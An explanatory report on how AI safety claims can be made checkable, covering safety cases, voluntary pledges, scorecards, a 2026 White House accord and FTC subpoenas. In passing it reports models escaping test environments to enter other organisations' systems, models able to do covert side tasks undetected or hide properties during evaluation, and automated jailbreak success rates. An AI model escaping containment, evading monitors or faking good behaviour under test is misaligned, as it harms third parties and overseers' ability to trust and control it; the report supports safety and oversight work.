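# Verifying AI Safety Claims: What Counts as Evidence Beyond Published Principles

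## What it takes to verify an AI safety claim

An AI safety claim is a statement about an AI system or its developer that is specific enough to be judged true or false. Verifying it means checking it against a written standard, using evidence that does not rest only on the claimant's word. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, often make statements about safety, and customers, insurers, regulators and the public must decide how far to trust them. Hardly any of these people can see how a company trained its model, which tests it ran, or which results it withheld.

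Many of the statements cannot yet be checked. "We develop AI safely and test it rigorously" could appear on almost any developer's website. No finding could contradict it, because it does not specify a system, a test, or a level of safety. With some work, though, the company or a critic can turn it into checkable claims.

### Principles, promises and claims

The sentence is a responsible-AI principle, a company's published statement of the values it says guide its AI work, such as safety, fairness or accountability. A voluntary commitment is a public promise to do something specific, with no legal penalty attached to the promise itself. The promises AI companies have made to the White House are examples. A safety framework is longer than either. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a developer's plan for assessing and mitigating the risks of its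 AI systems. It applies to the whole company and typically lists dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds above which a model needs extra protection, and explains how the company will measure them. A recent example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company's practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

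In each of these documents, a company describes what it values, promises or plans, while a safety claim is about how a system behaves or what a company did. Even a developer that fully follows its framework can release a dangerous model if it set the wrong thresholds, so Buhl and colleagues want developers to justify the framework as well as show that they followed it.

Criteria are the written standard a checker uses to judge a claim. Someone has to set them before the evidence comes in, because a developer that has already seen its results can usually find a standard those results meet. Besides test results, evidence can include design documents, records of the development process, experience with earlier systems and mathematical analysis, provided somebody can explain how they bear on the claim.

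The idea that AI developers should make claims of this kind goes back largely to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) by Brundage, Avin and colleagues. Its 59 authors, from AI companies, universities and research institutes, argued that ethics principles had spread through the industry but were not binding, and that outsiders had no good way of telling whether a company's conduct matched them. Critics had begun to talk of "ethics washing". The authors compared AI with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around the industry, not because of the company's advertising about safety. They added that recent crashes had shown that even these safeguards need watching.

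"Toward Trustworthy AI Development", a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, calls on AI developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. A promise to follow specified data-usage protocols can be checked, while a promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests" is too vague to check. One of the report's arguments is that if nobody can check safety claims, a company that cuts corners can make the same claims as a company that spends money on safety, and the careful company loses ground. The report's ten recommendations include third-party auditing, red-teaming, audit trails in software, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. It also concedes that some important claims cannot be verified.

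### From a principle to a checkable claim

"We develop AI safely and test it rigorously" makes two claims, one about how the company's systems behave and one about what its staff do. These need to be separated because evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. For example, a company can hold a meeting about every release and still ship a model that writes ransomware on request. As a claim about behaviour, "safely" is still too broad, so the developer has to address one kind of harm at a time, here help with cyberattacks. Biological weapons or bad medical advice would need separate claims. The developer then has to settle six things.

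A safety claim needs to specify the model version, because a claim about "Claude" or "our models" would obscure differences between versions. Developers replace their models every few months, and successive models differ in how safely they behave. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that on cyber-related test cases in its coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests that it should have answered.

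A safety claim needs to specify the model's settings and safeguards as well as its version, because the same model can reach people with different ones. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the properties and risks of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes two products with identical weights, the numbers that training fixes inside a model. Fable, which is on general release, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which is available only to vetted users, has looser ones. The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, also affects safety. On claude.ai, safety instructions in the prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test without them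 would not show how the model behaves for visitors to the site.

The claim must also specify who is making the requests, because the same safeguards can perform very differently depending on how hard that person tries to get round them. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives Anthropic's figures for the earlier Fable 5. The safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in tests where nobody made a specific attempt to get round them. When an automated attacker could continue for 400 turns of conversation and rewind whenever the safeguards stopped it, 5.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that the tasks were mostly simple and unrepresentative of real cyber usage. The claim must also define "request", since a 400-turn attack is not one request in the same sense as a single typed question.

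The threshold must then specify what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) grades each answer on a scale from 0, no help at all, to 1, as helpful as the same model with its safeguards removed. A developer could define "usable help" as anything above an agreed point on that scale. The permitted rate is harder to justify. One in 1,000 is a round number, and nothing about it shows that it is low enough. Buhl and colleagues sketch a threshold much closer to what people care about, a probability below one in ten million per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. However, no test of a chatbot can measure that probability directly. A claimant therefore has to trade relevance against testability and should acknowledge the trade-off.

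A safety claim must also specify the period it covers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because companies adjust their models and the surrounding software, and people start using them differently. It calls for every finding to include validity conditions, the facts that must stay true for the finding to remain applicable.

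Last, the claimant should write down what result would refute the claim. If the claim is a rate, such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000", a single failure does not refute it, and a small test with no failures hardly supports it. A model that gives usable help once in every 500 requests, twice the permitted rate, has about a two-in-three chance of getting through 200 test requests without a failure (0.998^200 ≈ 0.67).

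The sentence becomes two claims, written here for a fictional Model X. Claim A covers behaviour: *under its public settings, Model X version 2.1 gives usable help to fewer than 1 in 1,000 malicious cyber requests of defined types.* Claim B covers conduct: *every model change in the past year passed a documented safety review before launch.* The detailed terms might look like this.

| | Claim A (behaviour) | Claim B (process) |
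|---|---|---|
| System | Model X, version 2.1 | Every model that the company offered to users |
| Settings and safeguards | The public app, with its usual system prompt, filters and monitoring switched on | A "change" includes new weights, system prompts, filters and access rules |
| Users or attackers | People with ordinary accounts, who may rephrase a refused request but use no specialised attack tools; one conversation counts as one request | All staff with the power to launch a change |
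| Threshold | Usable help in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, drawn from a written list of types | No exceptions |
| Period | From launch until any listed setting changes, and for 90 days at most | The twelve months before a stated date |
| Refuting result | A rate on the agreed requests that is above 1 in 1,000 by more than chance would explain | One launched change with no review, a failed review, or a review dated after the launch |

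Confirming Claim B requires a complete list of the year's changes, although a single counterexample would disprove it. If that list comes from the review log, it will include only changes that were reviewed. Brundage and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, call this the completeness problem: to reach high confidence, somebody has to establish that the company has left out nothing material. For Claim B, the checker would want a second list from another source, such as the record of what the company's servers were running and when. The checker also needs criteria for "passed," because Claim B would be true whether reviews never stopped a launch due to excellent engineering or because reviewers approved every change without scrutiny.

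Together the two claims cover much less than the principle they came from. A company could satisfy both and still have its customers' data stolen, or run a more dangerous model internally that the public never uses. The 2026 paper uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole organisation. A narrow scope can also make a check pointless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A developer that chooses its own claims has an incentive to choose ones it can satisfy, so readers of a verified claim should find out who chose it.

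### Kinds of check, and who carries them out

People in the field use "audit", "evaluation", "verification" and "certification" loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology avoids the problem by calling all of these activities "third-party AI assessment" when outsiders do the work. The activities are easier to tell apart by the question each is used to answer.

A model evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or how it behaves under stated conditions. It measures how often a behavior occurs. For Claim A, an evaluator would send Model X a fixed set of malicious requests and count the usable answers. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as adversaries. It tests whether somebody can make the model fail and how hard that is. A red team can drop the fixed set and try whatever works.

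In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's claims, systems and practices against criteria and reports whether the claims are true and the developer's conduct meets the standard. An auditor may rerun an evaluation, read the red team's notes, interview staff and go through release records. Claim B calls for this kind of work because nobody can find out whether a committee met before Model X's launch by questioning the model. Certification is a third-party attestation about products, processes or persons, according to the international vocabulary reproduced in StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches*. A recognised body formally states that the requirements have been met, so the value of the certification depends on those requirements. No certifier could vouch for Claim A until somebody had written a standard that listed request types and specified a failure rate.

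*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or describes something. A developer can publish two hundred pages of evaluation results without verifying anything if it doesn't tell readers which claim the results were meant to settle or what result would have counted as failing.

It also matters who does the checking. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three parties: the supplier is the first, the purchaser or user is the second, and an independent body with no interest in transactions between them is the third. NIST lists government separately because of its role in regulation. A developer that runs the Claim A test on its own Model X makes a first-party check. A bank that repeats the test before buying access makes a second-party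 check, and a laboratory with no stake in the sale makes a third-party one.

Most existing evidence comes from first-party checks. Anthropic states that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, with outside evaluators contributing some. A developer has decent reasons to run its own tests, because it knows the system and can test versions that nobody else is allowed to use, but it also wants to sell the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* says outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Under the definition of verification above, a developer's own test is evidence, sometimes very good evidence, and it becomes part of a verification when someone else can examine how the developer produced it.

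Independent third parties often lack the access they would need to judge the risk, and an outsider who sees only the public product may have less evidence than the developer's most junior tester. The AI Assurance Levels, proposed by the same authors, are a four-step scale for stating how much confidence an audit supports when both independence and access are considered.

### Safety cases: joining evidence to a claim

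After the developer of Model X has run its test, somebody still has to explain why the results show that Claim A is true. In other industries, that explanation usually takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The paper dates the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. According to Buhl and colleagues, it spread because accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had shaken confidence in the older approach, under which a manufacturer only had to follow a set of design rules. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

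A safety case commonly consists of claims, evidence, and the arguments that link them. The top claim splits into sub-claims, which split again until each is small enough for evidence to bear on it. People tend to leave out the arguments. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence found in AI safety cases, and notes that a classification does not show how to assemble them.

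For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two routes. A developer can argue inability, meaning that the model could not do the harm even if it tried; *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works this out for cyberattacks. Or the developer can concede the capability and argue that the safeguards are good enough. Claim A takes the safeguards route, since it supposes that Model X would be useful to a hacker if nothing held it back. The nearest worked example is the one by Clymer and colleagues, and a case for Claim A adapted from theirs would need at least these sub-claims:

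- A1. The test requests resemble the malicious requests, of the defined types, that people really send. *Evidence: the judgement of cyber specialists, records of past misuse.*
- A2. The version, prompt, filters and monitoring in the test match what the public gets, or are weaker. *Evidence: configuration records.*
- A3. The testers were at least as able and persistent as the users whom the claim covers. *Evidence: their backgrounds, their pay, the hours they spent.*
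- A4. In the test, Model X gave usable help to fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, by a margin that chance does not explain. *Evidence: the graded results.*
- A5. Model X behaves in public use as it behaved in the test. *Evidence: reasons for thinking so, and monitoring after launch.*
- A6. The safeguards stay in place and keep working for the whole period. *Evidence: the company's rules for making changes, repeated tests.*

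Only A4 is a test result, and it covers one batch of requests. The other five claims extend that result to public use and to the end of the 90 days. In the published example, Clymer and colleagues cite only expert assessment for the claim that the requests are representative. For the claim that the safeguards will stay in place, they cite the developer's own procedural commitments and the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. The overall safety claim was supposed to improve on promises, but it still depends partly on one.

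Testing alone cannot support A5, the step that says the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it, because any further test is still a test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrow, bounded claims, but object to relying on them for claims of absence, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Although Claim A looks narrow, A5 introduces a claim of absence, namely that nothing in Model X makes it act differently outside testing.

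Clymer and colleagues fill the gap with reasoning. They argue that the test conditions are close to real use, that nobody with the means to tamper with the training data would plausibly want to help novices, and that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That last premise dates from May 2025 and can become outdated as models improve. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also reported that its monitoring had found no deliberate underperformance and no long-running strategic deception. A developer writing A5 today would have to make the argument again for its own model.

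For a claim as modest as Claim A, the more common weakness is probably A1. Hackers do not label their requests as malicious, so a test set full of obviously malicious requests will make the safeguards look more effective than they are. Logs of real use are of limited help, because monitoring counts only the malicious requests it detects and misses the ones that Claim A is about.

Even a sound case for Claim A leaves open whether the rate is low enough to matter. Clymer and colleagues approach that question with an uplift model. The yearly risk is the number of attempts at serious harm, times the damage per success, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over how long people are prepared to keep trying. The uplift is that risk with the AI assistant available minus the risk without it. Safeguards reduce the uplift by slowing people down. For example, a novice who makes five requests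 a day and needs 100 answers would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If getting round the safeguards takes another 15 days, the novice's chance of success after 35 days with the protected model equals the chance after 20 days with the unprotected one, and some people will have given up in between. Under this model, a refusal rate is only a rough proxy for what matters, how long the safeguards delay a determined person. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is similarly cautious. It says that red-teaming can measure how difficult a dangerous capability is to reach, but that linking this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

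Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases improve safety. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics say they give false assurance because an adequate case is very hard to write and about as hard to review. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case written to confirm a decision that has already been made. Feakins and colleagues think safety cases for AI are at risk of this because most are started only after the model is finished. The developer tests the model, fails to find a problem, and argues from that result. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that test flights are one step among many. A safety case for Claim A that followed this approach would cover whether the developer considered keeping hacking material out of the training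 data, who decided, and what they knew at the time. A checker cannot learn any of this by sending requests to Model X.

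## What published principles and pledges show

People without inside access to an AI company can still read the principles, pledges and frameworks it publishes. These documents are free to collect, and much of the research on how AI companies behave relies on them because better evidence is unavailable. They are more informative when the promises are specific and outsiders can see whether the company kept them.

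### Why principles are weak evidence

*The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) surveyed 84 sets of principles or guidelines for AI, most of which had appeared since 2016. Companies had written more than a fifth of them. Transparency came up in 73 of the documents, justice or fairness in 68 and avoiding harm in 60, but no principle appeared in all 84. These counts also overstate the agreement, because the same principle could mean different things. Some authors used "justice" to mean removing bias, while others meant a right to challenge a decision.

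Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, published *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* the same year. AI principles had come to resemble those of medical ethics, so he asked whether AI development has what makes principles work in medicine. Doctors and patients broadly share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with the user's. Medicine also has a long professional history that has established what good conduct means in particular cases, as well as ethics committees and other tested ways of turning principles into decisions. If a doctor behaves badly, the patient can sue and a medical board can withdraw the doctor's licence. Mittelstadt thought AI development had little comparable to any of this.

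Without that support, he argued, vague principles hide disagreements. People with opposed ideas of fairness can sign the same document and put off the argument until somebody has to build a system. The developer then decides what fairness means, and nobody can show that the decision broke the principle. Mittelstadt's conclusion is about guarantees, so principles may still influence a well-meaning team. But if a principle is compatible with almost any conduct, a checker learns almost nothing about how a company behaves by seeing that it published one.

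A defender of principles could answer that medicine had oaths long before it had licensing boards, and that AI may be at an earlier stage. Since 2019, companies have made narrower promises, often at a government's request, and researchers have tried to find out whether the companies kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to red-team their models, protect unreleased model weights, reward people who report vulnerabilities, label AI-generated audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can do. Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to monitor it from outside the companies.

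The researchers first had to turn the commitments into yes-or-no questions. They split the text into 30 verbatim excerpts, called indicators, and wrote criteria for each. The promise to empower trust and safety teams, for example, counted as kept if a company identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two of the researchers then separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described and 0 if they did not.

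The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the other 117 in discussion with their co-authors. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. Even after studying the commitments closely, they differed about a quarter of the time on whether a company had kept one, which suggests that many were too vague to check.

On average, companies satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30. Apple scored lowest, with 4, but had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places.

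The average score for the commitment on model-weight security was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but that is inconsistent with its own counts.) The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images. It overstates the industry's performance because half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images but received the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

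Some other points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got the point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit any constructive step, even when a company was also doing something that worked against it.

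### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies made a more demanding promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

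By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Whether a document exists is about the easiest part of a promise to check, and eight signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories and France's Mistral.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that did exist against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard, and a firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. G42, an Emirati company, came third with a framework that SaferAI had helped to write, a connection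 the study discloses.

The benchmark is deliberately hard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. To see what was already feasible, Stelling and colleagues combined the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. A hypothetical company with all of these provisions would score 54%, three times the median. So a large part of the median company's shortfall consists of provisions that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

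The more serious finding for anyone checking a company's claims is that the frameworks often provide no way to tell whether it has kept its word. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often rely on words like "severe" without a measurable condition, and most companies kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development. Some measure their risk relative to their competitors, so they would not be breaking their frameworks if standards slipped across the industry.

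When a promise was clear, it was possible to catch a company breaking it. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August 2025, no longer contained any.

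Other companies have also changed their promises. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that expert reviewers believed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A company can have good reasons for revising a framework, since early thresholds were partly guesswork. But Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened a commitment without clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments.

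### What a scorecard measures

The reviewers Axios cited were working on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), one of two scorecards that people often quote as if they ranked companies by safety. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, an expert panel graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the grades rest on public data and on information the companies supplied.

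The other scorecard, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rates developers only on what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the newest edition, the average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. The drop since 2024 may overstate how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies that put in more effort, by writing their own transparency reports and dealing more extensively with the index's researchers, scored considerably higher.

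Both scorecards and both studies of pledges depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, which limits what anyone can infer from a low score. A developer that has an excellent programme for detecting insider threats but says nothing about it gets the same 0 from Wang and colleagues as a developer with no programme. They point out that only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, so silence about the other seven did not break any promise. Silence can also be prudent, because describing in detail how a company guards its model weights would help thieves. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points for weight security, so the other companies could presumably have said something.

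A high score is no easier to interpret. One of the 30 indicators asks whether the company reports safety evaluations. The developer of Model X could earn that point whether it reported that its model gives usable help to one malicious request in 20 or to one in 20,000. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method. A company can score well for having capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch anything, and for promising an audit even if it then picks an incompetent auditor.

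*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that, by the end of September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their environments. These three companies ranked first, second and fourth in the July index. The public knows about the incidents only because the companies disclosed them, so the incidents don't show that the index had the order backwards. A developer that never looked for such incidents, or didn't disclose them, would have appeared to have a clean record.

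Scorecards also give conflicting results. The SaferAI study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the written frameworks, and Meta's contained firmer language. Anyone who reads that a company "ranks first for safety" therefore needs to know what the scorers looked at. The scores are more useful for deciding what to ask a developer. A bank considering buying access to Model X could look up the indicators on which the developer scored zero and ask it, under a confidentiality agreement, whether it does these things and what records would show it.

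### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, after those incidents, President Trump and six companies signed the year's most prominent pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote that the accord made industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the safety failures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

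Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
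- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that somebody fixes the problems they find.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent party assesses whether the controls are working.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

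The arrangement resembles one used by banks and other regulated companies, in which each layer checks the work of the one before. It improves on the 2023 commitments, which included red-teaming by outsiders but no auditor and no role for the board.

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them on 3 December. The left and middle columns below follow the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The right-hand column adds what an outsider would need in order to check each item.

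| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Who is on the team, and whether it can stop a launch |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the scope of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
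| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, and the date on which the company adopted them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping to the accord | The committee's membership and its findings |

Several of these now have deadlines, so someone can check, for example, whether a company has a contract with an auditor on 31 December. But signing a contract is a small part of an audit, and, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet its deadline and still have no audit report a year later. The promise about the board is even weaker. According to the White House statement, which The Jerusalem Post quotes in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to have" the committee meet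 by the end of January.

The minimum standards are also not due until a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so an auditor hired on time may at first have no criteria to audit against. The standards are internal, so each company can write its own, and six companies could pass audits against six different standards. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor. In the four layers, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. Customers and the public will know that an audit took place, but they won't know the findings unless the company publishes them.

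The accord sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. It creates no regulatory requirements, though it mentions that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting in October. The task force's leaders did warn AI companies that week that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", and two officials are running a working group on the accord. The government can put pressure on a company in many ways that the accord doesn't list, so breaking the pledge could still have consequences, but nobody can say in advance what they would be.

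The accord only partly follows the recommendations that Wang and colleagues drew from the 2023 commitments. They wanted each commitment to state a precise goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The accord now has dates, but no agreement on what evidence would count. They also wanted commitments tailored to each company's business, but Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, signed the same text as OpenAI. Finally, they recommended public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing on what the company had done about each commitment. The published deadlines include no such report, although it would take the companies very little effort.

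### What pledges are good for

Pledges are still useful because they give researchers and auditors something to check companies against. Wang and colleagues took their 30 indicators word for word from the White House text. An auditor hired by one of the six signatories can start the same way, using the four layers as a rough list of what ought to exist. A company that promises nothing is much harder to criticise. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so nobody can accuse the two companies of breaking them, but this hardly makes them safer than the companies that signed and fell short.

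Publishing a promise also puts pressure on the company and its competitors. Employees can cite it when arguing about a launch date, and competitors find it harder to claim that the same step is impossible. If the company later weakens the promise, anyone who kept the old version can show what changed, as happened with xAI's thresholds. California can also fine large developers for breaking their own published frameworks.

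Even where no such law applies, a false public statement about safety can have legal consequences. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 1983 policy statement defines a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that affects their choices. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Companies' privacy policies acquired legal force in this way. In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

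Legal enforcement works much better for specific claims than for principles. Courts generally treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable customer relies on, and "We develop AI safely" is close to puffery. A statement that Model X gives usable help to fewer than 1 in 1,000 malicious requests is an objective claim, and its developer would need to have evidence for it when publishing it. The law therefore gives companies some reason to stay vague, while customers and auditors who insist on checkable claims push them to be specific.

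The FTC is now examining what two of the accord's signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, have told the public. News of the investigation broke on 30 September 2026, the day after the signing, in Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). The agency had opened it in the summer, and in mid-October a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Citing a person familiar with the matter, Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. According to the same person, the FTC planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later and to make senior executives testify. On the day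 the subpoenas went out, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

The FTC requested both marketing materials and incident records, so it can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew at the time. None of the scorecards can do that, because they rely mainly on what companies publish or volunteer. The subpoenas gather evidence before possible litigation and do not show that either company deceived anyone. The inquiry also covers only part of safety. A developer could run a dangerous test without making any misleading statements, and the FTC's power to treat that test as an unfair practice towards consumers is much less clear than its power to act against a false advertisement.

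The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the task force that oversees the accord. He may therefore be well placed to notice when a signatory's conduct differs from its public statements, but he also has a stake in the accord appearing successful. FTC investigations are normally confidential, so if this one closes without a complaint or a settlement, the public will probably never see the documents.

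## How to test a model so that the result supports a claim

To test Claim A, somebody sends Model X a large number of malicious cyber requests and counts the answers that would help a criminal. Counting is the easy part. The testers first have to decide which requests to send, how many, and to which version of the product. Afterwards, somebody has to decide which answers were usable help and how much a count of zero proves.

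### Ability or safeguards

The testers first have to choose between two kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards, so the testers switch off refusals and filters as far as they can. Otherwise, a refusal would look like an inability. A safeguards test measures how much of that ability a user can still access with all the public version's safeguards left on.

A reader who overlooks a test's settings can badly misread its result. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test frontier models, published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. One of their tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 security flaws in V8, the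 engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable model with downloadable weights, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

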